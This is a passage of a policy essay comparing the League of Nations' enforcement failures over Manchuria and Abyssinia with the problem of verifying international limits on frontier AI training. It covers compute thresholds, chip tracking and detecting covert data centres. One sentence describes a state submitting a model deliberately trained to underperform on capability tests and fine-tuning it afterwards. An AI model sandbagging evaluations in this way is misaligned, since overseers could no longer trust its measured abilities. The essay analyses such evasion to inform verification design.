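# Enforcing limits on secret AI development, compared with stopping territorial aggression in the 1930s

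## The League's task in the 1930s and the task of enforcing limits on AI

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations in 1920 to keep the peace. It rested on collective security, in which all members promise to act together against any member that breaks the peace. Two great powers broke the peace in the 1930s. A great power here means a state so strong that others cannot coerce it without serious harm to themselves. Japan conquered Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931 and 1932. Italy conquered Ethiopia, which Europeans then usually called Abyssinia, in 1935 and 1936. The League condemned both conquests but did not reverse either of them.

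Some researchers now want states to make another collective promise, an international agreement to limit the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) and to check and enforce those limits. No such agreement, or "AI regime" for short, exists. If one did, the hardest state to hold to it would again be a great power, most likely the United States or China, so the League's experience is relevant.

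Limits on AI may be harder to enforce than the League's limits on aggression. An invasion happens in the open, on a known date, and has an immediate victim. A government might break limits on AI in secret, using machines that also have innocent uses. It might hurt no one at first, and it might be pursuing something that many people want.

### What League members promised

Four articles of the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, matter most here. The United Nations' *The Covenant of the League of Nations* gives their full text. Under Article 10, members undertook to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence, with the Council, the League's small executive body, advising on how to do so. Article 11 made any war or threat of war a concern of the whole League and let any member have the Council summoned at once. Under Article 15, the Council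 investigated disputes and tried to settle them. If it failed, it published a report with recommendations. If everyone on the Council except the parties to the dispute agreed to the report, members promised not to make war on a party that complied with it. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in disregard of Articles 12, 13 or 15 would automatically count as having attacked all the others, who undertook to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. The Council then had a duty to recommend what armed forces each member should contribute.

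Article 16 was less automatic than it looks. It applied when a member resorted to war in breach of the League's own procedures, such as the three-month waiting period in Article 12. Breaking the promise in Article 10 to protect territory did not trigger it. The voting rules were another weakness, because Council decisions needed the agreement of every member represented unless the Covenant provided otherwise. Article 15 excluded the parties' votes, but Article 11 did not, so a Council member accused under Article 11 could block a resolution against itself.

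Ten years before Japan invaded Manchuria, many member governments already wanted room to decide for themselves whether their promise under Article 16 applied. The U.S. State Department's annotated edition, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, records amendments to the article that the Assembly, in which every member had a vote, adopted in October 1921. Under them, the Council would have given an opinion on whether a breach had taken place, recommended a date for starting economic pressure, and let particular members join in later. Too few states ratified the amendments for them to take effect.

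### The two conquests

On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers staged a bomb attack on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, as a pretext for invading Manchuria. By the end of the next day Japanese troops held Mukden, Changchun and several other towns. They took Jinzhou in January 1932 and Harbin in early February, and on 27 February the last major Chinese commander in the region offered to stop fighting. Japan then ruled Manchuria through a puppet state, Manchukuo.

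The League imposed no sanctions on Japan. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine*, there was little support for economic punishment during a worldwide depression, and the American government did not think its interests in the region were important enough to justify force. Secretary of State Henry Stimson announced instead that the United States would not recognise any arrangement that violated American rights. The League sent a commission of inquiry, and on 24 February 1933, seventeen months after the explosion, the Assembly adopted a resolution against Japan, which cast the only opposing vote. Japan gave notice of withdrawal the following month and kept Manchuria until 1945.

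The League moved much faster over Abyssinia. Italian forces invaded on 3 October 1935, and by 7 October the other members of the Council had found that Italy had violated Article 12. Partial sanctions followed under Article 16. They left out oil, chiefly because Britain and France feared that an oil embargo would mean war with Italy. Italian troops entered the capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions on 15 July.

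Both offenders held permanent seats on the Council. Article 4 reserved places there for the principal victors of 1918, and Japan and Italy were among them. The body charged with identifying aggressors and organising the response therefore had two future aggressors sitting on it from the start. (The United States, which had the strongest economy of all, never joined the League.)

### Training runs, chips and weights

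An AI regime deals with something harder to picture than a province. A company makes a frontier AI system in a training run, a computation that often lasts months and gradually adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the system performs well. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without repeating the training. Engineers call running a finished model "inference", and a chatbot's every answer is produced this way.

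Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run a system. Engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a one followed by twenty-four zeros. Policy writers often use the word for the hardware too. CNAS (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes compute as specialised chips in very large data centres. A common unit for such chips is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100 chip made by the American company Nvidia.

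An AI regime can monitor and control chips. A frontier training run uses thousands of them and a great deal of electricity, only a few companies can design them, and only a few factories in the world can make them. Algorithms, the other main ingredient, offer no comparable means of control. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute, and a researcher can memorize an algorithm and take it elsewhere.

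A covert AI project is AI development that a state hides because an agreement forbids it. It could be a secret data centre with undeclared chips, a forbidden training run in a declared data centre, or a team working secretly on banned algorithms. Stolen weights or leaked methods would give any of these a head start.

### Two proposals for an AI regime

Two groups have worked out in some detail what states would have to agree on. The stricter scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers have long argued that AI much smarter than people would probably wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft agreement to hold off artificial superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans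 at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which could admit other states later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance. The proposal calls for nearly every state to join. The coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to states that join, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The proposal's case for such broad membership is that competitors are close behind. By its estimates, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and somebody would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

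The central limit is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which states must declare a training run or may not carry it out. Scher and colleagues set two. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone using between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Developers have already passed the upper threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. States could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

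A ceiling on compute alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. The authors cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 under the 10^24 ceiling after about fifteen months. The draft therefore also limits research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. The authors acknowledge that people will like this part least, and say they dislike it too.

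Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, would begin with the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, and the coalition would track each new chip from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. That limit makes sense given the chips' speed. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and in practice perhaps half of that, so sixteen would need around two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. Enforcement of the research limits would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers. It would be easier because few people have the necessary skills, by the proposal's estimate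 thousands or tens of thousands.

If someone cheats, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The proposal acknowledges that its methods for finding hidden violations do nothing to prevent open ones. Its export controls are aimed mainly at states outside the agreement, yet it lists covert projects by member states among the most likely ways the agreement could fail. If the violator were the United States or China, the Executive Council would have to act against one of its own founders, a position the League's Council was in twice.

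The other proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. It is a scenario with technical supplements, not a treaty text. In it, an American president of the late 2020s strikes a deal with China and both countries carry it out sensibly. The group recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen. The clearest short outline is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself.

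Here too the United States and China come first. Other states would join in a lesser role, which Astral Codex Ten compares to that of observers who don't quite have a vote. They would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator, and the other countries could see what those companies were doing.

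Plan A limits the pace of AI progress. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo says the main thing to forbid is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Companies would keep training better models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the scenario, progress pauses for some years at roughly the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives around 2040.

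The two schemes would make different acts illegal. The MIRI draft would prohibit a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP anywhere and for any purpose. Much larger runs would be routine under Plan A, and a state would cheat by doing them where the other side cannot monitor them or by exceeding the ceiling.

Under Plan A, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move the chips into licensed data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. Plan A estimates that the search would find all but about 1.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment is not ready, though Astral Codex Ten estimates that engineers could have it working in one to two years, and 80,000 Hours puts its cost at perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Companies would also have to publish most of what goes on in their research data centres, though not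 private conversations with chatbots, so that many more people might notice something odd.

One part of Plan A has no counterpart in the Covenant. Plan A warns that if the deal collapsed after some years, both sides would resume the race with far more chips than they had when they stopped. It therefore proposes that each government be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. Each government would control kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the data centres would be built in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

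*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a response to the scenario, objects that Plan A is only half of a deal, with plenty of detail on making compute visible to governments but no procedure for making decisions. That worry seems fair given Articles 5 to 16 of the Covenant, where the trouble often lay in who had to agree to what.

Neither scheme is near adoption. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20%. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, but no agreement limiting frontier AI is in force.

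### From the rule to the reversal

Enforcing either kind of promise, about territory or about AI, takes the same sequence of work:

1. **Define the breach.** States need a rule whose violation they can recognise. For the League it was a resort to war in disregard of the Covenant.
2. **Discover it.** In the 1930s this took no effort, since China and Ethiopia complained to the League themselves.
3. **Prove it to other governments.** That took four days with Italy and seventeen months with Japan.
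4. **Bring states to act.** Governments that accept the facts may still prefer to do nothing, as they did over Manchuria.
5. **Apply pressure in time.** It has to hurt enough, and soon enough, to change the offender's mind. Italy needed only seven months to win its war.
6. **Reverse the gain.** Otherwise the offender ends up with a fait accompli, a gain taken quickly so that others must accept it or pay to undo it.

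The four supposed differences between conquest and forbidden AI work affect different parts of this list. Secrecy mainly affects discovery, because a state might hide a building full of chips, at least for a while, but cannot hide its army's occupation of a province.

Dual use, meaning that the same technology serves permitted and forbidden ends, causes trouble both when states write the rule and when they try to prove a breach. Both tasks depend on distinguishability, or how easily one can tell a forbidden use of a technology from a permitted one. The same chips that would train a banned model also run a hospital's software, and an accused government would say it was using them for the hospital.

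The lack of an immediate victim matters most when states must decide whether to act. China and Ethiopia were League members whose delegates in Geneva could demand help by right. Nobody would be in quite that position when a covert training run began, although a rival power might well feel threatened.

Whether countries try to stop a violation also depends on how they expect to benefit from it. Many Japanese saw Manchuria as an economic lifeline during the Depression, but other countries did not share that benefit. A state caught with a forbidden AI system could offer other countries medicines or economic growth from it, and some of them might not want the state to stop using it.

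None of these differences has much to do with the last two steps, pressure and reversal. Over Abyssinia, the League got through the first four steps in reasonable order and failed at the fifth. An AI regime could be worse off than the League in every respect the contrast covers, and its success could still depend on something the contrast leaves out. The League's cases also may not have been so clear. People at the time plainly found the Manchurian case difficult, and the League's own inquiry blamed both sides for the conflict.

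The League's failures to stop Japan and Italy are thin evidence. They involve one organisation within five years, and they are not independent, since Mussolini had watched Japan get away with it. Both offenders were also great powers. When Greece invaded Bulgaria in 1925, the League got the Greek army to withdraw within days, and any government that considered aggression but was deterred by the Covenant does not appear in the record. There are no cases at all of enforcing limits on AI. The 1930s can therefore help show which steps in enforcement failed under pressure, and whether secrecy or the lack of a victim would make a particular step harder, but two failures out of two cannot give a probability that an AI regime would hold.

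## Writing a rule whose breach can be recognised and dated

League members had trouble applying rules against aggression, even though an army has either crossed a border or it has not. Article 10 of the Covenant protected them against "external aggression" and Article 16 punished a "resort to war", but the drafters defined neither phrase.

Governments knew about the gap. In 1923 the League sponsored a draft treaty that called aggressive war an international crime. According to the Nuremberg judgment, which the French history site PHDN reproduces, about half of the 29 governments consulted favoured the text, and the main objection was the difficulty of defining the acts that would count. The United Nations' *Question of defining aggression* (1952), a history of these efforts, quotes the Belgian delegate Henri Rolin, who reported for an Assembly committee in 1931 that a satisfactory list of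 the marks of aggression, or of self-defence, seemed "difficult and even impossible". On 26 September 1931, eight days after the explosion at Mukden, the Assembly approved a convention for cases in which one state's troops entered another's territory without a state of war. Under its terms, the Council could act to get the troops out and would look for the guilty party only if peace could not be restored otherwise, but too few states ratified the convention.

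### The bomb at Mukden

An accused government could always plead self-defence, and at Mukden Japanese officers faked the grounds for that plea. Two officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded the railway, had a plan ready by the end of May 1931. They chose a stretch of line that had no military value but was about 800 metres from a Chinese barracks, so that they could blame the garrison. On the night of 18 September a lieutenant set off a small charge beside the track. It damaged about a metre and a half of one rail, and a train ran over the spot minutes later. By morning Japanese guns were shelling the barracks. The Kwantung Army's commander had not approved the plan, and the war minister had sent a general to restrain the plotters, so Japan's diplomats were soon defending an operation that their government had apparently not ordered.

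The League's Lytton Commission did not accuse the Japanese of planting the bomb, and the Library of Congress's catalogue entry for the commission's *Situation in Manchuria* still blames "anti-Japanese activists". The commission nevertheless found that Japan's operations that night were not "measures of legitimate self-defense", a finding quoted in Time's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners*. United Press Association's *Japan in Manchuria* reported that a League committee agreed in February 1933, but allowed that officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves. Neither body had to determine who planted the bomb, because a damaged rail could not explain why Japanese troops were in Changchun, some 300 kilometres up the line, a day later.

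Border crossings did not always mark the start of aggression. Japanese troops had guarded a railway on Chinese soil in Manchuria since 1905, so they crossed no frontier on the first night of the 1931 invasion. Reinforcements crossed from Korea, then a Japanese colony, three days later. Italy's invasion was easier to date, because its army marched into Ethiopia from Italian colonies on 3 October 1935. But Italy, like Japan, did not declare war. It told the League that Ethiopia's mobilisation had forced it to act, and the two sides had already fought in December 1934 at the wells of Walwal, in a region where nobody had marked the border.

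In both cases, the League did know which towns had been taken and when. Governments argued about what to call the occupation of Mukden and whether Japan had a good reason for it, but not about whether or when it had happened.

### Listing the acts

In February 1933 the Soviet delegation to the Disarmament Conference in Geneva proposed defining the aggressor as the first state to declare war on another, invade or bombard it, land troops there without permission, or blockade its coast. The draft also listed excuses that would not count, such as disorder and bad government in the invaded country, danger to foreign residents, capital investments, boycotts and frontier incidents. Many of these resembled Japan's case over Manchuria.

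A committee under the Greek jurist Nicolas Politis reworked the draft, and in July 1933 the Soviet Union and several of its neighbours signed the result in London. In the text of IILJ's *Convention for the Definition of Aggression* (1933), the aggressor is the state that is first to do any of five things:

1. declare war on another state;
2. invade its territory, with or without a declaration of war;
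3. attack its territory, ships or aircraft;
4. blockade its coasts or ports;
5. support armed bands that have invaded it, or refuse to act against them.

Article 3 added that no political, military, economic or other consideration could serve as an excuse.

Under this text Japan would have been the aggressor even if the railway bombing had been the work of Chinese soldiers rather than staged. The track was Japanese property on Chinese soil, so damaging it was not one of the five acts, and an annex ruled out injury to a foreign state's material interests as a justification. But the committee left out a useful clause from the Soviet draft, which counted it as aggression when troops who were abroad by permission stayed longer, or spread further, than their host allowed. That clause would have covered exactly what the railway guards did.

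Many governments disliked this approach. A prosecutor at Nuremberg, in a speech that PHDN also reproduces, recalled the British fear that an automatic definition would become "a trap for the innocent and a signpost for the guilty". The United Nations history records related objections that no list could be complete and that a state could commit aggression while avoiding the listed acts. Britain, France, Italy and Japan all stayed outside the Convention. The Soviet Union, which had proposed it, invaded Finland, another party, in November 1939, after accusing Finland of a shelling, which Finland denied. The phrase "the first to commit" gave governments an incentive to invent an earlier act by the other side.

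Limits on AI would face the same objections, and they would also have to distinguish forbidden activity from permitted activity that looks much like it.

### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, observes that almost all technology is dual use, so the label by itself explains little about which technologies states manage to control. The paper looks at two other properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two look different, whether developers build them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how fast one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. It matters because inspectors who examine a widely used technology also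 see a great deal else.

They scored 24 weapons technologies on both properties. Because some scores changed over time, this produced 29 episodes, and they checked whether states had agreed on limits in each.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Agreements | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Both | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | All, though victors imposed three on defeated powers | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
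| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Three | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses (the "dead zone") | 5 | One, without verification | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites after 1970 |

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers tried to freeze their missile forces and failed, largely because Soviet space launchers and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos and space rockets had grown larger, so each side could tell them apart by satellite, and the two sides agreed on limits. Space weapons became harder to distinguish from civilian spacecraft. Once a spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators kept asking for the Space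 Shuttle to be on the list of banned weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, but they scored the episodes themselves, and only five fall in the dead zone. One of those five is motor vehicles, which states seem never to have tried to limit. The anti-satellite case is stronger evidence because American officials gave verification as their reason at the time, although some historians attribute the failure to worsening relations.

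Interwar inspectors met the same difficulty. According to the online appendix by Vaynman and Volpe, the Allies told their inspectors in Germany after 1919 to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery for war material. Many machines could do both jobs, and the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under the guise of railway work.

### Where large training runs belong

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because they expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose deep in the code, and they expect it to spread through both armies and industries. In their appendix, they give semiconductors and high-performance computers the same two scores as AI, although they left both out of the data because neither can be a weapon or weapon platform by itself.

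That placement fits a rule about what an AI system is for. A limit on the size of training runs avoids the question, because an inspector would need to know how large a run was but not who ordered it. States have narrowed rules in this way before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 banned the weapons but left the production of fissile material legal, under inspection. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which everyone could see. Whoever writes a rule therefore has some choice over how easy a breach will be to distinguish from permitted activity.

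Training is also less widespread than AI in general. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But the chips used to train models are also used to serve customers, often in the same building. Chemical technology, which has few military uses and many industrial ones, may be the closest precedent. States agreed to intrusive inspections for chemicals, though chemical companies pressed for limits on them to protect trade secrets. AI is likely to be a harder case, because armies want it for far more than one kind of weapon.

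Where AI belongs depends on the regime. Under a flat ban like MIRI's, large training runs would sit close to nuclear technology, because they would be hard for outsiders to judge but confined to a few actors. Under Plan A, companies would keep training large models up to a ceiling, and a forbidden run would differ from a permitted one mainly in how capable the resulting model was. That would put AI much nearer the dead zone. Neither placement is permanent, because if training came to need less compute, forbidden runs would look increasingly like ordinary computing.

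### What a compute threshold counts

Governments use training compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model will be, because compute can be estimated in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, while danger can't be measured before the model exists. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. A high threshold also exempts nearly every company.

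A compute threshold makes it possible to date a breach to the hour. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, ten thousand H100s running at about half their top speed, or roughly 5 × 10^18 operations a second, would pass it after some 56 hours. Diplomats in 1931 could not have dated the start of a "resort to war" so precisely. But only the people running the machines would be certain to know when the breach happened.

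The count also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold regimes all attach duties to training compute and none to inference, although a model can often do better work when it uses more compute on each answer. It cites four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to build a frontier model under the limit: fine-tuning a smaller model (training it a little further on chosen material), reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra compute at inference. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A state could therefore train a model legally under inspection and add the dangerous capabilities afterwards with very little compute.

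Companies could also get around a compute limit by dividing the work. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and six companies each spend 9 × 10^23. If they train six separate models, every company and every model stays within the limit. But if each company passes its weights to the next for further training, the final model will have been trained with 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, though no company has exceeded its allowance. To close this gap, the rule has to count the compute used to train a model and all the models it descends from. Lawyers would then have to decide what counts as descent, and whether a model trained on another model's answers inherits that model's total.

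### How a fixed limit ages

MIRI's proposal cites a rate at which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^23, in two years. At sixfold a year, it would take 10^24 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^22. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of the yearly reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. The last column of the table shows how long the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would need to do the computation.

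| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | About four years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | About five months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | About forty days |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP | About ten hours |

If the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP, a developer within the rule could in two years train a model that would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, or 3.6 × 10^25 at the faster rate of sixfold a year. To keep the permitted capability constant, states would have to cut the limit to 1.1 × 10^23, or 2.8 × 10^22 at the faster rate. Each cut brings more ordinary computing under the rule and gives developers reason to hide smaller sites. *The Closing Window* describes an end point at which a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on compute would probably stop working.

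Numerical limits also became outdated between the wars. The Treaty of Versailles limited new German armoured ships to 10,000 tons. In 1931, welding and diesel engines let a German yard launch a ship of roughly that size, though secretly somewhat over the limit, with 11-inch guns. Other navies' cruisers of that tonnage carried 8-inch guns.

The ageing could slow, however, because the estimates come from a period of open and well-funded research, which an AI regime might restrict. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher, lead author on the MIRI proposal, guesses that a credible ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold saving would take ten years or more. He also points out that some of the most important algorithmic improvements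 show their full benefit only at large scale, which a compute limit would rule out. But he expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement comes into force, and they are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements made after training contribute a further factor of three a year. It also warns against extrapolating gains from one source over many orders of magnitude, since compute and algorithms work together. The range from 3 to 60 is too wide for a negotiator to responsibly fix a timetable of cuts in advance.

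### Other ways to draw the line

Some of these weaknesses come from using compute as the measure, so drafters might base the rule on tests for dangerous capabilities instead. Such a rule would not become outdated, because it would measure the danger directly. But inspectors can test only a model that already exists, and by then the offender has the weights. A government that meant to cheat could also submit a model trained to do badly on the tests, then fine-tune it afterwards to restore its abilities. The drafters would also need a fixed standard for which models the rule covers. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, companies adopted a definition of frontier AI that *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarises as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That works for a voluntary pledge, but in a treaty, what counted as frontier AI would depend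 on the best model anyone had, including models that nobody had disclosed.

A ban by type of research would target the algorithms that make thresholds go out of date. Scher deliberately leaves open where the boundary should lie. He reports a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep twice that many chips, so much of the forbidden work could be done within its limit. A breach would also be hard to date, since a method for running hospital software more efficiently may turn out a year later to be a method for training larger models.

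A rule about where AI chips may be kept comes closest to a border. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. By that principle, an unregistered cluster of AI chips is a breach on the day inspectors find it, whatever it is computing. The accused state could not excuse the cluster by saying it ran a hospital, much as Japan could not have used its story about the railway as an excuse under the London Convention. The rule would catch harmless people, such as a university that forgot to register a cluster, and it would not settle what licensed data centres may do. It also depends on a list of the chips it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, and those become important if the compute needed to break the agreement keeps falling.

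An AI regime would probably need the place rule for undeclared sites and a compute threshold inside declared ones, with capability tests to catch gains that the declared work does not explain. Such a rule would be easier to apply than the Covenant's because states could define a breach in advance and an inspector with access could date it.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that breaching it does no direct harm. Japan's seizure of Mukden injured China immediately, whereas a training run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP injures nobody, and the resulting model might be no more dangerous than those already in use. A government that wanted to excuse the run would therefore have a reasonable argument, which would get stronger each year the threshold went unrevised.

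The drafters would therefore have to settle who may change the threshold. If every reduction needed fresh ratification, some might never take effect, as happened with the League's amendments to Article 16. A technical body that could lower the limit itself would keep it up to date, but governments would be agreeing to a limit without knowing what it would be in five years.

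## Discovering a secret breach

China took the invasion of Manchuria to the League three days after the explosion at Mukden, and Ethiopia reported the Italian attack on the day it began. An AI regime would usually have no victim to report a breach, so someone would have to look for a forbidden training run, often without knowing whether there was one to find.

The difficulty of that search depends largely on the size of the project. Much of the verification research published in 2025 covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months. Inspectors could check a declared data centre by comparing its records with what its chips could have done. They would also need some assurance that no state had an undeclared data centre, or enough scattered chips to do the same work.

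### What a large project gives away

Electricity use is probably the clearest sign of a hidden site. In March 2025 the largest AI data centre, xAI's Colossus, held roughly 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, a hidden site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw 750 megawatts, most of the output of a nuclear reactor. Chips improve by about a third each year in calculations per watt, so by 2029 the same computing power might need only about 230 megawatts. The site would still need a large grid connection or its own power station, and it would give off nearly all of that power as heat, which satellites can detect.

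Purchases of the chips can also be traced, because the few companies that make them keep sales records. At the 2025 price implied by MIRI's draft, about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, 500,000 of them would cost around $16 billion. Large buildings, cooling equipment and construction crews are visible from the air.

Researchers can reveal a secret project by going quiet, even if none of them leaks it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Frontier AI research depends on a similarly small group. A member of MIRI's technical governance team estimates that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and guesses that without the best 500 researchers, algorithms would improve at a third of the present rate. If a few dozen of those people disappeared,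 their colleagues would notice.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective at finding covert projects. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

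A secret project is more likely to be exposed if more people work on it. If each person on a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of revealing it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 staff does so in a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 50 staff it is 5%. Scher points out that AI research currently needs both human experts and compute, but would need only compute once AI systems could do the work themselves. Automation could therefore remove insiders, who are one of the best sources of information about secret projects.

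### Research on a few chips

Small research clusters are hard to detect. About half of the recent innovations that Scher reports on needed no more than eight H100-equivalents, which is more than most consumers own but would fit in a single server. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all, though he did not study the question in detail. Eight chips draw about as much power as a few electric ovens, and their owner could have bought them for any purpose.

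Only eight of the 28 methods on Scher's list are aimed at covert projects. Most of the others, such as resident auditors, automated code review and chip monitoring, need a declared organisation or a data centre that inspectors already know about. The eight include interviews, sting operations, international search warrants and polygraphs, although Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening staff.

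Inspectors have a better chance of catching small-scale research when a state tries to use the results. Some methods show their value only at large scale, so a state would want to test its new ones at that scale. If it did so on monitored chips, inspectors reviewing the training code would see an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from. This check fails if the state has a large hidden data centre, which is why Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

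States might also hesitate to use the powers they had. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. Scher cites these inspections as a model for AI but adds that no state has yet requested one.

### How many chips might escape

Estimates of how many chips monitors would miss rest mostly on judgment. In response to the objection that China would cheat, the MIRI researcher who counted the experts guessed that monitors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The researcher gave no calculation and said that nobody knows the real number. The total should shrink as hidden chips wear out, because factory inspections would make them hard to replace, but the researcher knew of no good estimate of how long chips last.

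Plan A's supplement on covert projects models a case in which China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million.

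The figures that people quote from Plan A describe covert projects of quite different sizes. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the total. Soon after publication, a reader took a median of 1.5 million from the supplement, and a co-author replied that this number did not yet allow for the chance that monitors would find the chips later. Astral Codex Ten assumes that China hides 1.5% of the total, which would be 3 million. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's interview, report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. That figure does not measure how many chips a determined government could move beforehand.

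All of these numbers come from people who favour an agreement. The best outside evidence comes from US controls, in place since 2022, on selling advanced chips to China. CNAS (2025) collected reports of one smuggler who handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and of a Chinese company founder who estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the smuggler's price of $50,000 each, that would buy fewer than 300 H100s.

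The founder was guessing, and C4ADS counted only the shipments it could document, so neither number measures the whole leak. But the gap between them is so large that trade records probably show only a small part of it. C4ADS also looked at a company that had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into South-East Asia, and could establish only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. An AI regime would track new chips better, since both sides would have inspectors at the factories, but it would depend partly on trade records to find chips sold before the agreement.

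### What a hidden share of compute can do

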